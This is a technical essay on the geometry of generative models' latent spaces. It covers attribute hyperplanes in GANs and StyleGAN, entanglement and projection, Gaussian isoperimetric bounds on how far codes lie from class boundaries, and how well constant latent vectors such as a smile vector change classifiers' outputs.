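*Adapters as Data* encodes adapters that each represent one person's face. In experiments it calls "face algebra", it takes the codes of two people, A and B, and decodes their differences, their midpoint and several weighted sums. The resulting pictures look sensible except for the one from the plain sum z_A + z_B, which the paper says falls outside the natural range of the latent space.

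That explanation is incomplete, because the paper reports that z_A + 2z_B works even though it is longer than z_A + z_B. If the two codes have equal length and are at right angles, z_A + z_B is 1.41 times as long as either code, and z_A + 2z_B is 2.24 times as long.

The plain sum fails because adding the whole of z_B adds the features common to all faces a second time. This is not evidence against shared directions. An attribute vector is a difference between codes, so those common features cancel out. The expression z₁ − z₂ + z₃ also avoids the problem, because its weights add up to 1.

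The paper's editing experiment is more relevant. It fits one direction for each attribute to about 5,700 adapters and adds that direction to several people's codes. The baldness direction gradually removed a person's hair while leaving the rest of the face much the same. Edits for gender and glasses were also clear, but the oval-face edit was barely visible. Directions that were better at ranking unseen adapters by the attribute tended to produce better edits, though some of those adapters represented people who also appeared in the training data.

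The codes have 79,872 coordinates, far more than the number of training examples, so many different directions fit the labels equally well. A direction fitted to the raw adapter weights, without the autoencoder, produced a similar edit, so the shared effect was already present in the weights and the learned latent space preserved it.

In *FLAT*, Sun, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder that represents images and texts in the same space, and decoders that produce either. In one example, they took the encoding of a lighthouse scene, subtracted that of a sunrise and added that of a full moon at night. The result decoded to both a picture and a caption of a lighthouse under a full moon.

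They also measured arithmetic on 1,000 image searches, each consisting of a picture and a requested change. The search code was

z_query = z_image + α · [(z_added − z_neutral) − (z_removed − z_neutral)]

where z_added and z_removed represent phrases from the request and z_neutral represents the phrase "a photo". With several phrases, the differences are summed. Among 1,000 candidates, the closest image was the correct one in 33% to 44% of searches, depending on how many tokens represented each image. The correct image was among the top ten in 80% to 83%.

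These rates are well above chance, but Sun and colleagues chose α using the same searches, so the rates are somewhat optimistic. The best values of α were between 3 and 8, so the plain difference between phrases pointed in a useful direction but was too short. They do not report how often the unedited picture alone would have found the target, so it is unclear how much the arithmetic helped. The searches also compare codes without decoding them, and each request supplies its own vector. A high success rate would therefore show that many different vectors can be useful, but not that any one of them has the same effect on every image.

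## Linear boundaries: whether a hyperplane separates the classes

Adding a vector to an image's code changes the image's class if it moves the code across the latent boundary, even if the vector's effect varies across the latent space. If that boundary is a hyperplane, one direction leads across it from every code on the starting side. For several attributes of faces, researchers have found hyperplanes that separate clear examples almost perfectly, but the results for less clear examples are harder to interpret.

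### What a hyperplane implies

Let n be a hyperplane's normal, a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. If the hyperplane passes through the origin, nᵀz is the distance from a code z to the hyperplane, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, the first paper on InterFaceGAN, model an attribute's score as proportional to this distance:

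s(g(z)) = λ nᵀz

Adding αn to the code then gives

s(g(z + αn)) = λ nᵀz + λα nᵀn = s(g(z)) + λα

because nᵀn = 1. Every score rises by λα, so n is a shared direction. No other vector of the same length changes the scores more.

The model assumes that the boundary is flat and that the score changes at a constant rate. The score z₁(1 + z₂²) satisfies only the first assumption. Its boundary is the straight line z₁ = 0, but adding 1 to z₁ raises the score by 1 for some codes and by 5 for others. A long enough step along z₁ still changes the class of nearly every code, so adding a constant vector can work without a constant rate.

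Like Creswell and colleagues, Shen and colleagues start from smooth interpolation and reach the hyperplane by assumption, but they then test it.

### Half a million generated faces

The test used faces from Progressive GAN (PGGAN), whose latent codes have 512 coordinates. Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and had a classifier score each one for smile, age, gender, glasses and pose, meaning whether the head turns left or right. For each attribute, they selected the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They fitted a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the hyperplane with the widest gap between two classes, to the codes of 70% of these faces. They then tested the hyperplane on the remaining 6,000 selected faces and on the 480,000 they had not selected:

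| Attribute | Held-out confident examples | The other 480,000 faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Glasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |

The confident examples come from the top and bottom 2% of the scores, so they exclude half-smiles and middle-aged faces. Shen and colleagues chose them because the classifier is more likely to mislabel ambiguous faces. Many of the other faces have codes near the boundary, where a small error in the label or the hyperplane puts a face on the wrong side.

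This selection can explain the whole gap. If the smile score and the distance nᵀz are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and the smile score is centred on the boundary, the hyperplane classifies a share ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π of all faces correctly. An accuracy of 78.5% corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.78, and the same hyperplane would classify more than 99% of the most extreme faces correctly. The measured figure is 96.9%, so the gap between the columns is not by itself evidence of a curved boundary.

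A correlation of 0.78 leaves about 39% of the variation in the score unexplained. That remainder could reflect a curved boundary, errors by the classifier, or both. Fitting a nonlinear classifier to the same codes would help distinguish these possibilities.

If the unexplained part of the score stayed the same during the move, adding the constant vector 3n would turn about 98% of the unsmiling faces into smiling ones, even though the hyperplane classifies only 78.5% of faces correctly. Most of the hyperplane's errors involve faces close to the boundary, and a vector of this length moves them well past it.

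The 80.1% accuracy for glasses is puzzling. A hyperplane through the origin puts half of all Gaussian codes on each side, so it can reach that accuracy only if at least 30% of the faces count as wearing glasses. But Shen and colleagues describe glasses as very rare in PGGAN's output. In their longer 2020 paper, they report that letting the hyperplane move away from the origin made little difference. Either the test counted many more faces as wearing glasses than people would, or glasses were an exception to that finding.

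### Could the separation be an accident?

With enough dimensions, a hyperplane can separate almost any two groups of points, even if the labels are random. This holds for up to about twice as many points as dimensions, or about 1,000 points for PGGAN's codes. Shen and colleagues used 14,000. With that many randomly labelled points, perfect separation is practically impossible, and a least-squares fit would classify only about 58% of its own training points correctly.

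The accuracy on held-out faces is more direct evidence. A hyperplane fitted to random labels would classify only about half of new codes correctly. The smile hyperplane classified 96.9% correctly, so it must reflect how PGGAN arranges its faces.

Shukor, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space*, had much less data per dimension. They encoded photographs from CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA, into the W+ latent space of the generator StyleGAN2. W+ gives each of the generator's 18 layers its own code of 512 numbers, for a total of 9,216. They fitted an SVM for each of the dataset's 40 attributes, using at most 15,000 encoded photographs for training. Even random labels would almost certainly be separable with so few examples in so many dimensions, so only the held-out accuracy is informative. It averaged 83.4% and ranged from 63.5%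 to 97.9% across attributes.

Shukor and colleagues also trained an invertible neural network to rearrange the codes so that hyperplanes separated the attributes better. The average accuracy rose to 91.3% and the lowest to 82.2%. A hyperplane in the new space corresponds to a curved surface in W+, so the improvement suggests that curved boundaries separate these photographs better. The researchers conclude that the hyperplane assumption is "not perfectly true".

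The averages probably overstate how well hyperplanes work, because a classifier that always answers "no" is very accurate for a rare attribute such as baldness. However, fitting 9,216 weights to so few codes may have lowered the accuracy in W+, and the network that rearranged the codes was trained on attribute labels. The size of the improvement therefore does not directly measure curvature.

### StyleGAN's two latent spaces

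StyleGAN allows a cleaner comparison because it represents each image by two codes. It draws a code z from a Gaussian distribution in a space Z, and an eight-layer mapping network turns z into a code w in a second space, W. The rest of the generator produces the image from w and random noise.

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* explains why boundaries may be more curved in Z. Suppose the training photographs include men and women with short hair but only women with long hair. If masculinity and hair length each had a straight direction in Z, some Gaussian codes would represent men with long hair. The generator should not produce such faces, so training has to bend the layout of Z until no codes represent them. W has no fixed distribution and can leave the region for long-haired men empty, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending.

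The paper measures how well hyperplanes separate classes in each space. For each of 40 attributes, a classifier labels 200,000 generated images, and the less confident half is discarded. An SVM then predicts the remaining labels from the codes. The conditional entropy H measures how uncertain the label remains once we know the SVM's prediction. The separability score combines all the attributes:

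separability = exp(Σᵢ Hᵢ)

A perfect set of hyperplanes would score 1. The table compares these scores with perceptual path length, where a lower value means smoother interpolation:

| Generator | Space | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Z | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Traditional, with mapping network | Z | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| Traditional, with mapping network | W | 324.5 | 6.52 |
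| Style-based, without noise inputs | W | 446.2 | 3.61 |
| Style-based, with noise inputs | W | 200.5 | 3.54 |
| Final design, two-layer mapping | W | 217.8 | 6.25 |
| Final design, eight-layer mapping | W | 234.0 | 3.79 |

The exponential exaggerates the differences between scores. A score of 170.29 corresponds to an average entropy of 0.128 per attribute, and a score of 3.79 to 0.033, while a fair coin has an entropy of 0.693. If the classes were balanced and both kinds of error equally common, these scores would correspond to error rates of about 2.8% and 0.5%. These low rates depend on leaving out the less confident images.

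The table is the best evidence so far that smooth interpolation and linear boundaries are different properties. Adding noise inputs reduced the path length by more than half but hardly affected separability. Without these inputs, the generator has to derive details such as the placement of hairs from the code, so a small step in latent space can probably rearrange many of them. That makes interpolation less smooth without changing whether a face is smiling. A deeper mapping network made interpolation slightly less smooth but improved separability considerably.

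The 2020 InterFaceGAN paper found the same advantage for W. Hyperplanes separated confident examples well in both of StyleGAN's spaces, but on the full set they did much better in W than in Z. The difference is more likely to come from the layout of the codes than from the classifier's errors on ambiguous faces, which Shen and colleagues suggest may explain the poor results in Z. The same classifier labelled the faces for both spaces, so its errors should have affected W as well.

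Linear separability therefore depends on the space used to represent the images as well as on the images. The same faces with the same labels can have a nearly flat boundary in one space and a more curved one in another.

### Why ageing a face can add glasses

Editing one attribute often changes another, which researchers call entanglement. For example, making a face older may also give it glasses. If the hyperplanes for two attributes have unit normals n₁ and n₂ that are not at right angles, moving the code one unit along n₁ also moves it n₁ᵀn₂ units along n₂.

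In PGGAN, the product for age and glasses was 0.38, so a move of 3 units towards old age is also a move of 1.14 units towards glasses. If the codes are standard Gaussian and the scores exactly linear, this product should equal the correlation between the two attributes' scores across generated faces. Shen and colleagues measured both:

| Attributes | Product of normals | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
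| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The close match supports the linear model for PGGAN without relying on counts of classification errors near the boundary. The correlations also resemble those in the training photographs, where older men are more likely to wear glasses.

To change one attribute without the other, Shen and colleagues subtract the part of n₁ that lies along n₂:

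n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂) n₂

The new direction is perpendicular to n₂, so in the linear model it leaves the second attribute unchanged. For age and glasses it is n_age − 0.38 n_glasses, with a length of about 0.92. The code has to move about 8% further along this direction than along n_age to age the face by the same amount. In the examples shown, this projection makes it possible to add glasses without changing a person's age or gender.

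Projection did not work in StyleGAN's W, where the normals were already almost at right angles. The subtraction therefore changed very little, and making a face older still tended to add glasses. The 2020 paper measured this by scoring 2,000 faces before and after editing. Moving along the age direction in W raised the age score by 0.54, the gender score by 0.03 and the glasses score by 0.20.

If scores were exactly linear in w, a move at right angles to the glasses normal would not change the glasses score. The score rose by 0.20, so the fitted hyperplane does not fully describe how glasses depend on w. Shen and colleagues suggest that the hyperplanes in W may be inaccurate and that a nonlinear classifier might help. Hyperplanes classify faces better in W, but the model in which scores are proportional to distance from the hyperplane fails there in at least one respect.

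Researchers still use projection. In *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026) edited individual facial movements, such as raising the inner eyebrows, in the latent space of a diffusion autoencoder. They projected out unwanted attributes such as glasses, but warn that this can weaken an edit when two attributes overlap, because it also removes part of the useful direction. For movements that often occur together, they instead included the other movements' labels when fitting the direction.

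The average absolute correlation between movements was 0.16 in real photographs and 0.09 in the edited ones. Each edit was meant to activate exactly one of 12 movements. If every edit had done so, any two movements would have had a correlation of −1/11, or about 0.09 in absolute value. The result is consistent with edits that activated only the intended movement, though some movements could still occur together despite the low average.

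Adding a constant vector only shifts the expression a face already has, so Kirchner and colleagues first used a neural network to make the generated faces neutral.

### Choosing a direction across the boundary

Moving along the normal is the shortest way to cross a hyperplane, but it does not always give the best edit. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* compares SVM normals with differences between class means. The normals worked better for subtle changes such as rosy cheeks, and the differences of means worked better for larger ones such as baldness or a beard. The paper's explanation is that an SVM may rely on a few coordinates that distinguish the classes well and ignore others that the edit also needs to change.

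A direction can therefore be good for classifying faces but poor for editing them. For example, if bald people in the dataset usually had wrinkled foreheads, an SVM might use wrinkles to detect baldness. Moving an encoding along the normal to the SVM's hyperplane could then add wrinkles without removing any hair.

Moving a code across the boundary may also not be enough to produce a realistic image of the other class. *Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs for GAN-based Image Editing* (2021) illustrates this with two groups of codes whose shapes differ so much that no single vector moves every code in one group into the other. Suppose one class fills a tall, narrow strip and the other a small disc to its right. A vertical line separates them, but no single shift moves the whole strip into the disc. This matters more in W, which can have empty regions, than in a Gaussian space, where codes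 lie close to the boundary on both sides.

The paper's remedy is to let the direction change as the code changes. *StyleFlow* (2020) also uses nonlinear paths, and attributes some failures of GANSpace's edits to adding the same direction to every face. In one example, an edit meant to change an attribute other than gender turned a woman into a man. Such examples don't show how often constant directions fail.

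### Moving too far

In PGGAN, Shen and colleagues found that edits along the normal worked well near the boundary, but that faces moved more than about 5 units from it no longer looked like the same person. Under the Gaussian prior, fewer than one code in a million lies that far from a given hyperplane, so the generator was trained on almost no codes from that region.

A shift of this size makes the code extreme only in the direction that controls the attribute and barely changes its length, so checking the length would not reveal the problem.

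How much of a person's identity survives also depends on the attribute. For the 2020 paper, Shen and colleagues used a face recognition network to compare faces before and after editing, with 0 meaning no difference and higher values meaning less similarity:

| Edit | PGGAN | StyleGAN, Z | StyleGAN, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Editing smiles changed identity least of the five attributes in all three spaces, so smiles are a favourable case for testing a constant vector. W preserved identity best for both edits. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail over long distances "due to the linear assumption" and suggest nonlinear edits to fix this.

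### Reversing a linear classifier's score

If a classifier is linear in the latent code, we can calculate an edit that changes its answer without any search. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, do this with embeddings from models such as CLIP, which they decode into images with a diffusion model. Let w be the classifier's weights and v the direction in which we want to move. They add

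δ = −2 · (wᵀz)/(wᵀv) · v

The new score is wᵀz − 2wᵀz = −wᵀz, so a positive score becomes equally negative. If the classifier is not linear, the method first fits a linear one to its outputs.

For example, let w = (2, 1) and z = (1, 2), so the score is 2·1 + 1·2 = 4. If we may change only the first coordinate, v = (1, 0) and wᵀv = 2. The formula gives δ = (−4, 0), and the new code (−3, 2) has a score of −6 + 2 = −4. If we may change only the second coordinate, δ = (0, −8), which also gives a score of −4 but is twice as long. The shortest move is along w, with δ = (−3.2, −1.6) and a length of about 3.6. If v is almost parallel to the boundary, wᵀv is close to zero and the required move is very long.

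The formula uses the same direction for every code but adjusts the length. For the code (0.5, 0), whose score is 1, it shifts the first coordinate by only −1 instead of −4. The vector is therefore tailored to the code, though it is much simpler than one an unrestricted search would find. A constant shift of (−4, 0) would lower every score by 8 and so change the class of any code with a score between 0 and 8.

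Bender and Morik tested the method on hair colour in CelebA. They counted an edit as successful only if the original classifier changed its prediction and a separately trained classifier made the same new prediction, which helps to exclude adversarial examples. For a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings, the method succeeded on 49.0% of images, while three methods that search by gradient descent succeeded on 10.5% to 11.5%. For a convolutional network, which the method had to approximate with a linear classifier, it succeeded on 42.0%. The same three methods reached 12.0% to 26.5%, but another search method, SCE, reached 92.0%. The new method produced about 12 images per second, and the others produced at most 1.25.

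The 49.0% is surprising because the classifier was exactly linear and the formula reverses its score for every embedding, so the failures must arise after the calculation. Encoding the decoded image may not give back the edited embedding. Bender and Morik suggest that their method falls short of SCE because decoding loses detail and some edits leave the region that the decoder can handle, and both causes may apply here too. The decoder also receives a second code that preserves details of the original image, which may carry over some of the old hair colour. Some edits may also have changed the first classifier's answer but not the second's.

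A hyperplane that separates the codes of existing images is weaker evidence of a linear latent boundary than one that separates codes by what they decode to. Shukor and colleagues tested the first kind, using labels for the original photographs. In the InterFaceGAN experiments, the classifier labelled the generated images, so those hyperplanes directly approximate the latent boundary.

Bender and Morik also tried to make the hair-colour classifier ignore gender, which was strongly correlated with hair colour in its training data. Removing the gender direction from the embeddings raised average accuracy across the combinations of gender and hair colour from 55.0% to 66.8%. Training on edited images raised it to 72.3%. They attribute the difference to the fact that CLIP-like models often encode the same information in several orthogonal directions. A single hyperplane can then classify gender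 accurately, but an edit along its normal leaves the information in the other directions unchanged.

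## Distance to the boundary: how far a code must move

A vector that points straight across a boundary still won't change a code's class if it is too short. When codes are Gaussian and have many dimensions, nearly all of them are close to the boundary between two common classes, whatever the boundary's shape. We can therefore change the class of most images with a short vector chosen for each one, even if the latent space has no linear structure, but linearity matters when the same vector has to work for all of them.

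### Why the boundary is always close

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a limit on how far codes can be from the other classes. They assume that a generator makes images from standard Gaussian codes, but they assume nothing about the classifier. Suppose it divides the codes into two equally common classes, and we may add a different vector to each code, of length at most η. The share of codes whose class we can change is then

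share ≥ 2Φ(η) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This gives at least 38% for η = 0.5, 68% for η = 1 and 95% for η = 2. For comparison, a typical code in 200 dimensions has length 14.1.

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. In ordinary geometry, the circle has the shortest edge of all shapes with a given area. In the Gaussian version, probability replaces area, and the best shape is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a hyperplane. Take any set A of codes with probability Φ(a), and enlarge it by including every code within a distance η of it. The enlarged set has probability

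P(A enlarged by η) ≥ Φ(a + η)

with equality if A is a half-space. For smiling and unsmiling codes, each with probability ½ = Φ(0), the argument has three steps:

1. Enlarging the set of smiling codes by η gives a set with probability at least Φ(η).
2. Half of all codes were already smiling, so unsmiling codes within η of a smiling one have probability at least Φ(η) − ½.
3. The same holds with the classes swapped, and the two shares add up to 2Φ(η) − 1.

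A move of length 2 is enough for 95% of codes, whether the latent space has 2 dimensions or 2,000. Codes get longer as dimensions are added, however. A vector of length 2 is longer than most codes in 2 dimensions, but it is 14% as long as a typical code in 200 dimensions and 4% as long in 2,000. This is why the move needed to change a code's class looks so small in a large latent space.

Fawzi and colleagues also give a formula for any number of classes of any size:

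share ≥ Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + η) − Φ(aᵢ)]

where Φ(aᵢ) is the share of codes outside class i. With ten equal classes, vectors of length 1 can change the class of at least 89% of codes. The formula also shows what happens with a rare attribute. If 10% of faces wear glasses, at least 89% of the codes with glasses lie within 1 of a code without them, but the guarantee for the other direction is only 32%. With a flat boundary these shares are exact, so glasses are easier to remove than to add. Nearly half of the faces in CelebA smile, so the formula for equal classes fits the smile experiment well.

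The result depends on the codes forming a single Gaussian cloud. Zhang, Chen and colleagues object in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) that this assumption requires different classes to be close together in latent space. They study models that in effect have a separate generator for each class, so changing the Gaussian code alone never changes the intended class. An autoencoder's codes could also form separate clusters. If the codes for smiling and unsmiling faces formed two standard Gaussian clouds with centres 10 apart, adding a vector of length 2 could move only about 0.1% of them across the hyperplane halfway between the centres. Creswell and colleagues assume that their codes follow the Gaussian prior, but this is less certain because they give the KL term a low weight.

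### Flat boundaries are the hardest to cross

Half-spaces attain equality in the bound, so a linear boundary between two equally probable classes leaves as many codes as possible too far away for a shift of a given size to change their class. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that robust classifiers should have linear boundaries in latent space. This seems to contradict Creswell and colleagues, who credit their attack's success to near-linear structure.

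*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) also uses the half-space as its benchmark for robustness. The share of Gaussian points within a small distance r of a half-space's boundary is at most proportional to r. If the boundary passes through the origin, the share is about 0.8r, so about 8% of Gaussian codes lie within 0.1 of it.

A boundary with many folds brings far more codes within reach. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with a checkerboard. They cut every axis into intervals of length 1, which divides the space into cells, and give neighbouring cells opposite classes. In d dimensions, the share of codes within η of the other class is at least

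1 − (1 − η)ᵈ

for η up to ½. With 200 dimensions and η = 0.01, that is 87% of codes, compared with 0.8% for a hyperplane through the origin. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* makes the general point that curved boundaries are not necessarily easier to attack than flat ones, because what matters for each sample is its distance from the boundary.

### What linearity adds

Suppose a face smiles when the first coordinate of its code, z₁, is positive. The shortest way across the boundary is then along the first axis for every code, and only the distance differs. Adding η to z₁ changes the class of the unsmiling codes with z₁ between −η and 0. No vector of length η could move the other unsmiling codes across, so this constant vector does as well as vectors tailored to each code. It succeeds on 68% of unsmiling codes at length 1 and 95% at length 2. Subtracting it changes the class of the same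 percentages of smiling codes.

The difference between the class means works well here too. The positive half of a standard normal distribution averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the two means are 1.60 apart along the first axis. Adding this difference changes the class of about 89% of unsmiling codes. Changing 98% requires a vector of length 2.33. A random vector of length 2 typically moves a code only about 0.14 towards or away from the boundary, which changes the class of about 11% of the codes on one side and none on the other.

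Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a result that complements the isoperimetric inequality. They were studying classifiers that take a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, but the mathematics also applies to Gaussian codes. Suppose a class starts with a share p of all codes, and we add the same vector v to every code. The share that is still in the class afterwards is at least

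Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖v‖)

and it falls this low if the class is a half-space with its boundary at right angles to v. For p = ½ and a vector of length 2, the share falls from 50% to 2.3%. So a flat boundary is the hardest to cross with tailored vectors, but it also lets a constant vector empty a class most completely.

### Three boundaries that are not linear

The table compares a flat boundary with three others in a 200-dimensional Gaussian latent space. Each boundary puts about half of all codes in the smiling class. The third column gives the share of codes that could change class if each had its own vector, of the same length as v, added to it.

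| A face smiles if | Constant vector v | Tailored vectors | No smile → smile, adding v | Smile → no smile, subtracting v | All codes smiling after adding v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ is positive | length 2, along the first axis | 95% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| z₁z₂ is positive | length 2, along the diagonal | 99.8% | 84% | 13% | 86% |
| the code is longer than 14.1 | length 2, any direction | 99.5% | 17% | 1% | 58% |
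| its checkerboard cell is "smile" | length 1, along any axis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the second row, v adds 1.41 to both z₁ and z₂. A frown has one positive and one negative coordinate, so it becomes a smile if the negative one is above −1.41, which is true of 84% of frowns. Subtracting v is much less effective at turning smiles into frowns. Smiles with two negative coordinates stay smiles, and those with two positive coordinates become frowns only if exactly one coordinate changes sign, which happens 27% of the time. Averaged over the two groups, 13% of smiles become frowns.

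A different vector, which subtracts 1.41 from z₁ and adds 1.41 to z₂, turns 84% of the smiles into frowns. An attacker with two vectors, one for each change of class, can therefore succeed without a linear boundary. Longer vectors would bring both success rates close to 100%. If the attacker uses only one vector, adding it for one change and subtracting it for the other, the two rates always average less than 50% under this rule.

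When the length of the code decides the class, tailored vectors work very well, because lengthening or shortening a code by 2 is nearly always enough. As with the circular boundary between plain and patterned images, a constant vector works for at most one of the two class changes. Adding a vector of length 8 in any direction makes about 99% of the short codes long, but no constant vector makes more than about 2% of the long codes short. Most codes in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to any given vector, so adding it usually makes them longer.

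The checkerboard is the opposite case. A step of 1 along any axis moves every code into a neighbouring cell and so changes its class, while a step of 2 leaves every class unchanged. A constant vector can therefore change the class of every code even though the boundary is nothing like a hyperplane.

### What the two signs of the smile vector show

Creswell and colleagues used one Δz with both signs for the attacker's convenience, but this also makes their result more informative. If either the product rule or the length rule held, the vector would fail in at least one direction. Success with both signs would therefore rule out both rules, which smooth interpolation alone would not do.

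The success of both +Δz and −Δz is therefore better evidence for a near-linear boundary than the interpolations are. Even the worst-case success rates for the independent setting with the L2 penalty, 66% and 48%, average 57%. This is above the product rule's limit of 50%, but a 7-point margin in a test on 100 faces is too small to be conclusive.

The checkerboard would pass the same test, so the test cannot prove that the boundary is flat. A further check would be to add Δz to faces that already smile. With a flat boundary they would keep smiling, but on the checkerboard they would all stop. By Cohen and colleagues' result, if half of all codes decode to smiling faces at first, the share that do so after we add a vector of length L to every code is at most Φ(L), and only a flat boundary at right angles to the vector reaches this limit. Short vectors distinguish flat boundaries from curved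 ones most clearly. At length 1 the limit is 84%, and the product rule reaches only 64% with a vector along the diagonal, whereas at length 5 many curved boundaries would come close to 100%.

Creswell and colleagues do not report what Δz does to faces that already smile, or give its length. They ask whether a receiver could notice a shift in a single coordinate. Without a shift, about 0.5% of values lie outside the range from −2.807 to 2.807. A shift of 1 raises this to 4%, a shift of 2 to 20% and a shift of 5 to 98%. But a vector of length 2.33 would be enough for a 98% success rate if the boundary were flat and passed through the origin. If that vector were spread evenly over all 200 coordinates, it would shift each by only 0.16, so testing coordinates one at a time would almost never reveal it.

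### Measured distances

Fawzi and colleagues measured how far codes are from the boundary in two DCGANs. They trained one on SVHN's house numbers and one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. For each generated image, they searched for the shortest latent vector that changed a classifier's answer. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the codes lie, as a fraction of the average code length:

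| Dataset | Upper limit from the theorem | Measured, three classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.016 | 0.0061 to 0.0066 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.0025 to 0.0036 |

Codes with 100 coordinates have an average length of about 10, so a quarter of the SVHN codes lie within about 0.06 of the boundary and a quarter of the CIFAR-10 codes within about 0.03. Fawzi and colleagues consider the limit a reasonable baseline because it has the same order of magnitude as the SVHN results.

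Curvature can't explain the whole gap, because ten classes cannot reach the limit even with flat boundaries. Each class would have to be a half-space, and ten half-spaces cannot fill a space without overlapping. A fairer comparison is a classifier that computes ten independent linear scores from the code and picks the highest. Its boundaries are made of flat pieces, and a quarter of codes would be no farther from a boundary than about 0.013 times the average code length. The SVHN distances are about half of that, and the CIFAR-10 distances are between a fifth and just over a quarter.

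This suggests that the real boundaries are curved or broken into many pieces, especially on CIFAR-10. The search may have missed shorter vectors, in which case the boundaries are even closer. However, it tested only for changes in the classifier's output, so some of the nearby boundaries may surround small pockets of misclassified images rather than separate real classes. Each dataset also has ten classes, and the boundary between smiling and unsmiling faces may be simpler. Shen and colleagues' tests on PGGAN don't show whether it is, because they measured accuracy, not distance.

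One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers had adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to the pixels. Fooling it took a pixel change ten times as large as for the same type of network without this training, but the latent distance increased by only 20%, from 0.0030 to 0.0036. A classifier can therefore become more robust to pixel changes without its latent boundary moving much further from the codes.

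### Distance when the boundary is exactly linear

In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) used existing networks, kept fixed, to turn images and texts into vectors, and trained linear classifiers on those vectors. They then searched around each example, up to a fixed radius and number of steps, for a point where the classifier's answer changed.

The success rates of these searches varied widely, even between equally accurate classifiers. If flat boundaries made a change of class easy, all the searches should have done well. On handwritten digits, the success rates for two encoders differed by 65 percentage points, although the accuracy of their classifiers differed by only one. This comparison is hard to interpret because both searches used the same radius, and one encoder may produce longer vectors than the other.

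Retraining only the linear classifier avoids this problem. The next table shows how much accuracy and success varied, in percentage points, between classifiers trained on the same vectors from different random starting weights:

| Data | Encoder | Range of accuracy | Range of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | 0 | 33 |
| Handwritten digits | ViT | 1 | 22 |
| Chest X-rays | ViT | 0 | 6 |
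| Film posters with plot summaries | ViT and RoBERTa | 2 | 59 |

Gemou and colleagues explain the differences with two quantities. One is the distance to the boundary, which they estimate as

distance ≈ |g(z)| / ‖∇g(z)‖

where g is the gap between the scores of the two most likely classes. For a linear classifier, g changes at a constant rate, so this is the exact distance to the hyperplane between those classes. The other quantity is local support, which they measure as the distance from z to its 20th-nearest example of the target class. The distance to the boundary predicted success much better than accuracy did, and adding local support improved the predictions further.

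Their search resembles adding a constant vector. Each step raises the target class's score, and with a linear classifier, the direction that raises it fastest is the same everywhere. All examples with the same target class therefore move in the same direction, and only the distance varies. The length of each step also depends on the size of the classifier's weights. When Gemou and colleagues penalised large weights more strongly, the boundary moved further away and success fell, but shorter steps may have contributed to the fall in success.

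Local support matters because a point just across the boundary may be far from any real example of the new class. Gemou and colleagues separate supported changes of class from unsupported ones. In one search to turn an 8 into a 3, the standard method failed and stopped at a distance of 11.32 from the nearest examples of a 3. A version that also aimed for nearby examples succeeded and ended at a distance of 6.06. Gemou and colleagues did not decode the resulting vectors into images, so a supported change may still not produce a convincing picture. For the smile vector, the equivalent check would be whether z + Δz lies near the codes of real smiling faces.

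### Linearity in pixels and in codes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a different linear explanation, for adversarial examples made by changing pixels. Suppose a classifier computes the score wᵀx from the pixels x. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by wᵀδ. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from δ = ε · sign(w), which raises every pixel with a positive weight and lowers every pixel with a negative one. The score then rises by

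ε · m · n

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. With 12,288 values, ε = 0.01 and m = 0.02, the increase is about 2.5. Changing each value by the same amount in a random direction would typically change the score by only about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst perturbation for such a classifier is a constant vector, added to every 3 and subtracted from every 7, just as Δz is used with both signs. People can still read the perturbed digits, so the perturbation would not count as a success in the smile experiment.

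The two explanations also concern different functions. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that classifiers respond nearly linearly to pixels. Creswell and colleagues' explanation requires the decoder and classifier together to respond nearly linearly to the code. Fawzi and colleagues point out that a classifier can be highly nonlinear in the image and still have a linear latent boundary, because the generator is nonlinear too, so evidence for one kind of linearity is not evidence for the other.

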